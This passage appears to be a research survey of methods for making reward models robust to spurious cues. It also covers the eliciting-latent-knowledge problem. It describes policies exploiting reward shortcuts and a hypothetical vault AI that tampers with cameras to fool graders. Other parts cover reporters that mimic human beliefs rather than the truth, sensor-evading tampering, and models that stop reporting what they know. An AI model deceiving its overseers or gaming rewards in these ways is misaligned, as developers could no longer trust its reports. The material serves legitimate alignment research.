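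Liu, Xiong and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma-2-9b-it, a nine-billion-parameter language model, with and without the new pairs. Adding these pairs raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The researchers suggest that artefacts matter less in mathematics and coding.

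The policies also improved. With DPO, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and the average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. Without the ties, the win rate was 51.7%, and the score on the MT-Bench benchmark was slightly higher than with them. The pairs with one on-topic answer therefore produced most of the gain.

In a further test, the researchers added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of winning answers before training. They then added the same words to some of a language model's answers and had each reward model choose the best of 8 or 64. RRM chose answers with the added words less often than the ordinary reward model did. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that comparing answers with random ones from other prompts is effective.

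RRM's labels depend on the assumption that a difference visible without the prompt has no value. This is reasonable for bold text but less so for courtesy or clear grammar. If one of two off-topic answers is abusive and the other polite, RRM still labels them a tie. The method also has trouble with shortcuts that depend on the prompt. Agreement with the user's opinion, for example, usually disappears when an answer moves to another prompt, so training on that tie does not discourage the shortcut.

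### Rewriting one attribute at a time

An off-topic answer is usually easy to recognise, so a reward model learns little from RRM's pairs about the finer differences between two relevant answers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with CROME, a method that also rewrites answers.

CROME first prompts a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) to list the attributes that matter for each question. For a question about the causes of global warming, these might include accuracy and conciseness. The model then rewrites existing answers, changing one attribute at a time and leaving the rest alone as far as possible. If an answer is weak on the attribute, the model improves it in that respect, and the new version is labeled as preferred. If the answer is strong on the attribute, the model makes it worse in that respect,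 and the original is labeled as preferred.

These rewrites often change other things too. A more accurate explanation may also be longer, and the reward model could learn to prefer length. CROME therefore places pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. In one example, two summaries of a seventeenth-century comedy appear under a question about computer cables. Their accuracy about the play no longer matters, so the reward model has to give both the same score despite their differences in length and style.

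A filter then keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain. Training uses the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with each tie labelled in both directions.

Srivastava and colleagues trained RRM, CROME and an ordinary reward model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, again starting from the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. These models compare two answers directly.

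| Test | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| RewardBench reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| Correct answer at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, CROME was slightly worse than the other two. A developer who checked only those pairs would have rejected it. Its gains appear on other distributions, as one would expect if the ordinary model had learned population correlations. The last row of the table is a subset of RewardBench in which preferring the longer answer is always wrong, so it tests length bias directly.

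reWordBench applies 23 changes that should leave the ranking of answers intact, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. CROME beat RRM on 21 of them, with a median gain of 5.6 percentage points. But four changes account for about three quarters of the average gain, and CROME did 31 points worse when the change was appended code. On the newer RewardBench 2, it beat RRM overall but was worse at mathematics and at following precise instructions.

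CROME also improved the selection of the best of 32 answers to RewardBench prompts. A GPT-4 judge preferred CROME's choice in 45% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 22%, with the rest tied. After DPO, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 59.9% with CROME, 56.2% with RRM and 52.4% with the ordinary model.

### Which parts of CROME matter

Srivastava and colleagues report that training on only the upgraded and degraded answers, without any ties, gave a RewardBench average 3.5 points above RRM. Adding the mismatched-question ties raised the advantage to 5.4 points on RewardBench but lowered it from 9.2 to 8.1 on reWordBench. Another kind of tie did best on reWordBench, with a gain of 12.5 points. In these ties, a language model rewrites the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping much of the loser's style. The best kind of tie therefore seems to depend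 on the test.

RewardBench accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced the question-specific attributes with a fixed list of usually irrelevant ones: emojis, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice.

Reward models trained with CROME scored higher on RewardBench than the language models that wrote their new training answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85.0% when used directly as a judge, while a reward model trained on its rewrites scored 87.9%. Gemma-3-27B-IT, a weaker writer, scored 83.0% as a judge, and the reward model trained on its rewrites scored 85.2%. The rewriting process therefore adds something beyond the writer's own judgement. However, the researchers gave the judges no list of attributes and no special prompt, and a more carefully prompted judge might have narrowed the gap.

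Rewriting 600,000 answers also costs about $120, compared with $300 to train RRM. To compensate for this, the researchers gave RRM 50% more data. Its RewardBench average stayed at 82.5%, and its reWordBench score rose only from 63.9% to 64.5%, so in this case the kind of pair mattered far more than the number of pairs.

### Cues added by the rewriting model

Language models have recognisable styles, so rewriting answers with one can introduce new shortcuts. Suppose 100 upgraded answers and 50 degraded ones pass CROME's filter. The rewritten version wins in 100 of the 150 pairs, so sounding like Gemini correlates with winning at 0.33. Developers can prevent this by keeping equal numbers of upgrades and degradations.

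Using equal numbers of deliberately worsened and deliberately improved answers doesn't remove the cues that distinguish them, because the errors may have a typical form and the improvements a typical polish. In the image dataset POVID, for example, almost every losing answer could be identified from its inserted false details, even without the image. A reward model trained on degraded answers might likewise learn to detect inserted errors but miss the errors that a policy makes by itself.

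CROME shows the reward model the same two answers with a winner under the original question and as a tie under a mismatched one. This offers some protection against spurious cues, because a model that relies on polish alone will get the tie wrong. The protection works only for cues that are visible without the original question. If degraded answers tend to drift away from the question, for example, that cue disappears when the question changes, so the tie doesn't penalize reliance on it.

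Srivastava and colleagues prefer swapping questions to paraphrasing answers, partly because a paraphrase can accidentally change an answer's quality and its changes in style may not resemble the variation found in actual use. Swapping questions leaves the text of both answers unchanged, so it adds no new cues of this sort.

Developers could also rewrite both answers in every pair, which would make the writer's style less informative. A simple check is to train a small model to pick the winner without seeing the question. If it does well on the rewritten pairs, the rewriting has probably left a cue. Human judgements on a sample of pairs would show whether the rewrites changed quality in the intended direction.

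### Reweighting pairs that depend on style

Both methods use an ordinary reward model's errors to filter their new pairs. Two other methods rely more on the reward model's own behaviour, but one reweights existing pairs while the other searches for new answers.

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) test each pair while the reward model is training. They leave the losing answer unchanged and edit the winning one with fixed rules that remove headings, bullet points, repetition and flattering or formulaic phrases. The rules may also shorten the winner if it is much longer than the loser. For mathematics and code, the edited answer must keep every number and most of the original words.

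Let m be the winner's score minus the loser's before editing, and m′ the difference afterwards. The pair's sensitivity s is the average size of m − m′ over the edits, plus a penalty μ times the share of edits that make the loser score higher. The pair's weight is then

w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

Suppose m is 0.5, one edit changes it to 0.4, and another changes it to 0.1. The average change is 0.25, so the weight is 0.75. If the second edit changes m to −0.3 instead, the average change is 0.45 and half the edits reverse the preference. With μ = 0.5, s is 0.70 and the weight falls to 0.30.

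In the example of 100 pairs, giving the 70 pairs won by longer answers an average weight of 0.43 would remove the correlation, since 70 × 0.43 is about 30. But if the longer answer won all 100 pairs, weighting couldn't remove the correlation, because the set would contain no pair in which a good short answer beat a bad long one.

On the benchmark RM-Bench, DynaCF raised the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter reward model from 69.0% to 73.1% and that of an eight-billion-parameter model from 72.2% to 74.2%. The smaller model gained 8.7 points on the hardest examples, where style is a poor guide to which answer is better. On RewardBench 2, the smaller model gained 2.6 points and the larger model only 0.1. The method used about 12% more compute.

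When the researchers calculated sensitivity only once, before training, accuracy on RM-Bench fell to 66.4%, below the result for ordinary training. Sensitivity measured before a model has learned the task can't identify the shortcuts it will later use. Training directly on the edited answers, in addition to reweighting, did slightly worse than using them only as a test.

The value of s depends on the scale of the scores. If an edit reduces a margin from 5 to 4, the winning answer still scores much higher, but the pair receives the minimum weight of 0.1. DynaCF can therefore down-weight strong, valid preferences as well as shortcuts. It also detects only the features that its rules change and doesn't edit losing answers.

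### Searching for answers the reward model misjudges

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) search for good answers with low scores and bad answers with high ones. Their method, REFORM, doesn't use a list of features.

To find good answers that the reward model scores too low, REFORM starts with a policy trained to give preferred answers. At each step, it searches the policy's most likely next tokens and favours the one that gives the partial answer the lowest score, balanced against a term meant to keep the text fluent. Because the tokens come from this policy, the answer should remain good while its score falls. To find bad answers that are scored too high, REFORM uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and favours tokens that raise the score.

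REFORM's search covers only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, about 2,100 pairs in one of the two datasets and 3,800 in the other. These are the pairs the reward model predicts most confidently, and earlier work by Pathmanathan suggests they strongly influence training. REFORM keeps a new good answer if it scores below the original rejected answer, and a new bad answer if it scores above the original preferred one. It adds the resulting pairs to the dataset with the correct labels and trains a new reward model.

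Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two datasets about helpfulness and safety, using reward models based on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They altered test answers by adding padding, repeating or capitalising harmful phrases, or misspelling harmful words, then measured how much accuracy fell. REFORM improved robustness by an average of 35% to 45% and usually did better than RRM, with little change in accuracy on unaltered pairs.

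REFORM's labels depend on the policies that write the answers. If the supposedly good policy writes a bad answer and the reward model rightly gives it a low score, REFORM treats that score as an error and trains the model to raise it. The search makes such cases more likely because it looks for answers with low scores. Pathmanathan and Huang checked the generated answers with GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, and they note that developers could have people label the new pairs instead.

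DynaCF seems better suited to known style problems, because its rules take little compute and make limited changes. REFORM can find problems that nobody has listed in advance, but its labels are less reliable. The two papers use different datasets and tests, so their results don't show which method corrects more shortcuts.

### When one bias replaces another

Removing one shortcut from a reward model can leave it just as harmful. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing a single bias may redirect the policy towards another. Shortcuts tend to correlate with one another and with quality. If longer answers no longer earn extra reward, the policy can still gain by sounding more confident or by agreeing with the user.

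The *audit distribution* is the fixed collection of prompts and answers on which developers test a reward model. It is distinct from the answers a policy produces after training on that model. A typical mitigation measures how strongly the reward depends on length in the audit distribution and subtracts that contribution. The audit will then show no linear dependence on length, because the subtraction was designed to remove it. But the policy's answers come from another distribution, where the relations between length, confidence and quality may be different.

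The researchers classify the results by changes in the policy's true reward and in its other spurious features. In a clean success, the true reward rises and the other spurious features don't change. In a contaminated success, the true reward rises but another spurious feature also changes. In bias substitution, another spurious feature changes and the true reward doesn't rise. In overcorrection, the true reward falls and no other spurious feature changes.

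Their main theorem states that no score calculated only from the audit distribution can distinguish these four outcomes in every case, even if it uses the true reward of every audit answer. The proof varies only the starting policy and keeps the audit data, the reward model, the mitigation and the true reward fixed, so every audit score stays the same. The trained policies differ because training multiplies the starting policy's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(R(s, a) / β), where β is the strength of the usual penalty.

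In a simpler example than the one in the proof, suppose a reward model scores answers as quality + 0.5 × length + 0.5 × confidence, while the true reward is quality alone. The mitigation removes the length term. Let β be 1, and let the three features have a joint normal distribution with variances of 1 in the starting policy's answers. Training then changes the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward model's score. Removing the length term lowers average length by 0.5 and changes the average of every other feature by −0.5 times its covariance with length.

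| Starting policy | Covariance of quality and length | Covariance of confidence and length | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | Clean success |
| B | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | Contaminated success |
| C | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | Bias substitution |
| D | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | Overcorrection |

Policy C's longer answers tend to be better and less confident, perhaps because they include more explanation and caveats. Penalising length makes its answers worse and more confident. Policy A's longer answers tend to be worse, so the same penalty improves its answers. An audit that uses neither policy's answers can't distinguish the two cases.

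A second theorem, which follows almost directly from the definitions, shows that developers can identify the outcome if they measure the true reward and every spurious feature in the policy's answers with and without the mitigation. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying a mitigation on at least two starting policies from different model families and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy.

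### Evidence for bias substitution

To test this, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, subtracting a penalty for each token. The table compares results with no penalty and with the largest penalty, each averaged over four runs.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
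| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success. Without a penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the levels of the untrained model, which shows that the penalty caused the decline. It is less clear that the policy replaced one shortcut with another, because confidence rose by only 0.04 while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. The shorter answers may have left out useful reasoning, which would be closer to overcorrection. The penalty may also have been too strong, because the researchers fixed its size in advance rather than estimating it from the reward model's dependence on length.

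They also tested two published length corrections on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, one correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when the answers to all prompts were pooled. Within individual prompts, however, the four newest reward models then had negative correlations, three of them stronger than before the correction. Pooling had hidden this by mixing differences between answers with differences between prompts. The correlation within prompts is more relevant because the policy chooses among answers to the same prompt. After correction, one reward model's accuracy in choosing among answers to GSM8K problems fell by 3.6 points.

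The researchers found that none of 30 published works on correcting preference learning reported enough evidence to establish a clean success. Five showed the true reward falling in at least one setting, 12 showed an improvement in the policy but did not measure the other relevant features, and 13 did not measure the policy's true reward.

The theorem shows that audits can mislead, but not that they often do. A good audit score may still be useful evidence when the audit answers resemble the policy's. But Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy, so the problem also occurs outside constructed examples.

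### Varying features that nobody has named

RRM and CROME answer part of this objection because their mismatched ties don't target one feature. Two unrelated answers may differ in length, confidence, formatting and vocabulary, and the tie label discourages the reward model from using any of these differences. This leaves the policy fewer correlated shortcuts to exploit. Both papers also tested policies trained on their reward models, which is more informative than an audit alone.

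Those tests don't rule out substitution, because the main results include the length of the policies' answers but not their expressed confidence or sycophancy. Even the effect on length varied. Liu, Xiong and colleagues found that a DPO policy wrote shorter answers with RRM than with ordinary training. When Srivastava and colleagues trained RRM on a different preference dataset, the resulting policy's answers were about 6% longer than those of the ordinarily trained policy.

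Broad variation also works poorly against rare features. If a phrase appears in one answer in 1,000, two randomly chosen answers differ in it only about 0.2% of the time, so 10,000 ties include about 20 such pairs. A policy that discovers an undeserved reward for the phrase can use the phrase in every answer, just as the Sudoku policy learned to end its grids in 7. A search like REFORM's is more likely to find the phrase, provided the policies it uses can produce it.

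Features that depend on the prompt, such as agreement with the user, need a different kind of variation. To separate agreement from correctness, developers could keep the question the same and vary the user's stated opinion, so that the correct answer agrees with the user in half the cases and disagrees in the other half. But they would first have to suspect that agreement is a problem. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own tests, which can rule out substitution only among the features that developers measure.

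The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* distinguishes variation in irrelevant features from variation in the decisions, using a fork-recognition network as its example. Varying the lighting or surface pattern may help the network ignore them. In earlier work on drones, varied colours, textures and furniture in simulation helped a controller fly in real rooms. But a network trained only on forks with three to five tines may still misclassify one with six, however varied the lighting. It needs examples near the boundary of what counts as a fork, and someone has to decide how to label them.

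The essay proposes training language models on difficult decisions outside ordinary use, such as whether to help a user copy the model out of its developer's control. It reports no experiments and describes this training as one safeguard among several. The author warns that the added examples could fail if they conflict with what the rest of training rewards. Mismatched answers can't supply these examples, because they test only whether the reward model ignores differences that are irrelevant to the prompt. The added examples need labels from a grader who can tell which answer is right.

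## Questions whose answers the graders cannot check

For some questions, no grader can tell which answer is right. A shortcut can then agree with the truth on every example that people can label. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this case for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training a model to report facts that it uses in its predictions but that people can't observe.

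### A diamond, a camera and a reporter

Their example is a vault full of sensors and actuators, which an AI system operates to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes the start of a camera's video and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted footage the model rates highest. Many plans are too complicated to follow, so people have to judge them by the footage. A plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake can therefore score as well as one that stops a thief.

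To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the fake somewhere in its internal state. Developers therefore add a second model, the *reporter*, which reads that state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train the reporter on situations that people understand, such as those where the AI operating the vault is so weak that any tampering is obvious.

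Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human concepts. For example, if the predictor records what occupies each point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond is at any point inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person watching would conclude.

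### Where the two reporters differ

Suppose tampering always makes the camera show an untouched diamond and leaves no clue a person could find. The table gives each reporter's answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?", assuming the predictor is accurate.

| Diamond | Camera | Footage | Can graders label it reliably? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Working | Diamond | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
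| Stolen | Working | Empty pedestal | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| Safe | Tampered with | Diamond | No | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Stolen | Tampered with | Diamond | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The reporters disagree only in the last row. The training set contains only the first two rows, where both reporters are always right, so both get the same loss however many examples it has. If graders labeled the last row from the footage, they would write "Yes" and reward the human simulator.

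The correlation between "what a person would conclude" and the truth is a population correlation rather than a chance one, because the two match in every situation that graders can label. All of the human simulator's error therefore belongs to the shift term.

The search for good plans can make that error much larger. Suppose the predictor gives a plan with hidden tampering a 99.9% chance of ending with a diamond on screen, and gives the best plan without tampering a 98% chance. The search picks the plan with tampering, and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

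Most remedies for length or style rely on a grader recognising exceptions, such as good short answers. For these questions, nobody can label the exceptions, so the choice between the two reporters depends on something else, such as simplicity bias. Christiano and colleagues consider using this bias by penalising complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas the translator needs only a mapping for each concept, so the translator may be simpler when the predictor is small. But the mapping gets longer as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones, while the human simulator stays the same size, so the penalty could favour the wrong reporter if the predictor is complex enough.

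### Better-informed graders

One way to change the sample is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits weakness 9, while an observer checks weaknesses 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong in training.

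Christiano and colleagues reply that training could produce a better human simulator that checks all 100 weaknesses as an extremely careful person would. This simulator would match every label the operator can provide, but it would miss an attack that used a fact about transistors that no person knows.

AI assistants could teach the operator such facts, but this may take too much computation even if the assistants are honest and effective. Gradient descent can find patterns that improve predictions without producing an explanation of them, and an explanation that people can follow may take far more computation. With a fixed amount of computation, the predictor could therefore still use patterns that even the best-informed grader doesn't know about, and the reporter could learn to simulate that grader. A more speculative method searches directly for the description of the world that would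 let people predict best. That description might not contain anything recognisable as a diamond, and then people couldn't use it to label the question.

Developers could also train the reporter on a series of increasingly careful graders and hope that it extrapolates to the truth. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. After training on graders 1 to N, the reporter might simulate a somewhat better grader who can still be fooled. Tagging each example with its grader's number may not fix this, because the model may learn how the dataset was made and then behave badly when given a number that the process could never have produced.

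*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. It conditions the model on different levels of oversight quality during training, so that developers can later ask for the judgement of an "ideal" evaluator. The same objection seems to apply, because no training example shows what an ideal evaluator would decide in cases where every real evaluator fails.

### Simulations, extra sensors and masked inputs

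In a simulated vault, developers have all four rows of the table, because the program records where the diamond is. A reporter that copied human judgements would fail there. However, the Alignment Research Center doubts that developers can build simulations varied and realistic enough for the result to carry over to the real world. A reporter could translate directly in the simulation and imitate people outside it. If a learned model rather than a hand-written program generates the simulation, developers first have to find out what that model represents, which is the original problem.

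Hidden sensors give graders information that the predictor wasn't asked about. For example, developers could install a second camera and show its footage only to the people who label the data. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* argues that the human simulator could predict the hidden readings too, then work out what a person would conclude from all the readings. This may take little extra computation if the AI can notice the sensors or guess where people tend to put them.

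*Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a forum post, proposes comparing the predicted readings of hidden sensors with those of the sensors the planner optimises. A mismatch would suggest tampering, and the planner would gain nothing by fooling the hidden sensors. The post acknowledges that the planner might still find and tamper with all of them.

Another version trains a model to predict the reading of any sensor from its description, so that graders can consult thousands of sensors that nobody has built. But every description in the training data belongs to a real sensor, so when given an imaginary one, the model might predict what the data would contain if somebody had typed that description by mistake. Some tampering might also fool every possible sensor. The Alignment Research Center imagines tiny machines that replace the objects in the room and fake the result of any test.

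Graders could also run new experiments afterwards, such as X-raying the room. But if an AI designs the experiment, running it might tamper with the room and create false evidence of a problem. Developers could count only short experiments, on the assumption that revealing old tampering takes fewer steps than staging it. This can fail, as an example from the Alignment Research Center shows. Suppose tampering that takes 10N + 100 steps can be undone in N steps. An attempt of 200 steps then takes 10 steps to undo, and one of 3,100 steps takes 300. Developers would have to limit experiments to fewer than 200 steps, because 200 are enough to stage the simpler attempt in an untouched vault. Experiments that short could reveal the simpler attempt but not the more thorough one, which would therefore look safer.

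Masking removes random parts of the input to prevent a human simulator from determining whether the person saw a decisive clue. The Alignment Research Center expects a modified simulator to get around this by giving the most probable label. Because graders include an example only when they are confident, the simulator can also narrow down what they must have seen.

Another proposal uses series of similar situations, much like counterfactual pairs. In the first, a thief takes one second to put a screen in front of the camera. In the next he takes half a second, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. At that point the human simulator's answer changes abruptly, but the direct translator's doesn't. Developers could penalise abrupt changes without labelling the last case. However, they would need a way to measure how similar two situations are,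 and the predictor's internal state may not provide one. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, for example, adding the word "not" barely changes its state, even though the new sentence describes a very different world.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem using *causal influence diagrams*, which are networks of variables in which arrows show what influences what. Some variables describe the world, some are an agent's decisions, and some are rewards. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides.

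In a diagram of the vault, arrows run from the diamond's location to the footage, and from the footage to both the reporter's answer and the grader's judgement. The reward depends on whether the answer and the judgement match. Graders can't observe the diamond directly, so no arrow runs straight from its location to the reward.

An answer is *truthful* if it matches the world and *honest* if it is the value the agent considers most likely. An agent is *robustly capable* if it chooses the best policy under every change in the distribution of the variables. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that the agent perceives its inputs correctly, and that each question asks for the value of one variable. Some theorems also require that the answer affect only the reward. The first assumption excludes the case where the predictor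 has no concept of a diamond.

The positive result concerns agents whose observations are enough to determine the answer. Above some level of capability, such an agent's best guess is always correct, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The proof builds on Richens and Everitt, who showed that an agent close to optimal under many shifts must have a nearly accurate causal model. The true answer has probability 1 given the observations, so an agent whose estimate of that probability is off by less than a half still considers the true answer the most likely. Rewarding true answers therefore rewards honesty in these agents, as long as the evaluator recognises which answers are true.

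The first negative result covers evaluators whose mistakes an agent can learn to predict. Suppose that, for one recognisable kind of footage, the diamond is missing 60% of the time but graders write "Yes" 95% of the time. The honest answer, "No", earns the reward in 5% of cases and the dishonest answer, "Yes", in 95%, so every robustly capable agent will answer "Yes". Random mistakes do less harm. If the graders knew the truth and flipped 10% of their labels by accident, "No" would still earn the reward 58% of the time.

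The second result, the impossibility theorem, applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes some elsewhere. The goals "match the truth" and "match the evaluator" then have the same best policies on the training distributions, so an agent with either goal performs perfectly there. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce the one that matches the evaluator.

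The paper's title claims more than this theorem proves, because the theorem relies heavily on the indifference condition. Friedl and colleagues define indifference to mean that, for all the developers know, training may output either agent. The theorem wouldn't apply to a method with a known bias toward honest agents. Real training does have biases, and the theorem doesn't establish their direction or how often the bad outcome would occur.

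The abstract limits the result to feedback that depends only on the agent's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could also use evidence about a model's internal workings. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines one way to do this. In training data without tampering, the diamond keeps appearing on camera for a normal reason. Developers would identify that reason inside the predictor, then test whether it still explains the prediction on a new input. They would need examples free of tampering, but no labels for the hidden cases. Many details remain open, including how to find the explanation.

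### Whether honest answers generalise

The Alignment Research Center presents the counterexamples as possible failures and makes no claim about how probable they are. Its researchers argue from the worst case because they fear that a method that works on today's systems could fail with little warning soon after AI surpasses people. Christiano and colleagues still find it plausible that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter. The predictor has already inferred what is happening, and translating that inference may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

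Experiments can test this on questions whose answers the researchers know but withhold from training. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activations of a Llama 3.1 language model. They trained it with labelled examples of easy statements about which of two things is larger, then applied it to harder tasks and compared it with methods that use no labels.

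The best result came from distinguishing safe computer commands from malicious ones. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the easy-to-hard probe scored the safe sequence above the malicious one in 87% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. No other method exceeded 75% when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. With the eight-billion-parameter model, the probe reached only 67%. Two models on one task are weak evidence of a trend, though a larger model may represent the relevant facts more clearly.

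The methods did badly on other tests. When the researchers added a note to school maths problems saying that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. When the prompt asked whether political statements were true, the easy-to-hard probe and most other methods followed the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts. The probe can therefore pick up someone's opinion instead of the truth, much like a human simulator. None of these methods fine-tuned the model, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward training.

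Methods without human labels avoid copying the graders' mistakes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of labels that fit together well according to the model itself. On a task where human annotators were right only 60% of the time, this method brought out more of the model's ability than prompting with human labels did. But it did no better than guessing when the hidden rule was to prefer poems that mention the sun. The method finds a concept already prominent in the model, and in the vault example that could be either the diamond's location or what a viewer would believe about it.

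Labels can also cause trouble when they are more accurate than the model's own beliefs. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains models to admit that an earlier answer was false, then tests whether they become more honest about hidden objectives, which they often do. But on hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, most of the benefit disappeared when the training labels followed the true answer, and largely returned when they followed the model's belief. If a model believes its wrong answer, labelling that answer false trains it to report a judgement it doesn't hold. This fits the distinction that Friedl and colleagues draw between honesty and truthfulness.

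Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study models that judge whether a Python function is correct, a task where only one of the two verdicts can be checked. A program can confirm "buggy" by running an input on which the function fails, but no set of tests can prove "correct". The reward function gives b for every "correct" verdict, even on buggy functions, and r for an input that makes the function fail. If a model's proposed inputs succeed with probability p, trying to expose a bug earns an average reward of pr, so honesty earns more reward than calling a buggy function "correct" when pr is greater than b. For one three-billion-parameter code model, p was 0.735 before training, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b.

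This rule predicted the outcome well. In seven sets of experiments, which also covered logic puzzles and school maths, honesty never collapsed in runs that started above the threshold. It usually collapsed in runs that started below the threshold, unless practice raised p quickly enough. Rewarding "buggy" too heavily also did harm. When pr was three times b, two code models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

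On the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov also fitted a probe to the model's internal state before reward training. The probe could still read the correct answer after the model's honesty had dropped sharply. The model had kept the information but stopped reporting it, as a human simulator would.

Developers of the vault could copy this reward by giving the reporter a bonus for exposing tampering that people can then confirm. This would help with tampering that becomes obvious once someone points it out, but not with the case that worries Christiano and colleagues most, in which people couldn't confirm the tampering even with the best explanation they could get.
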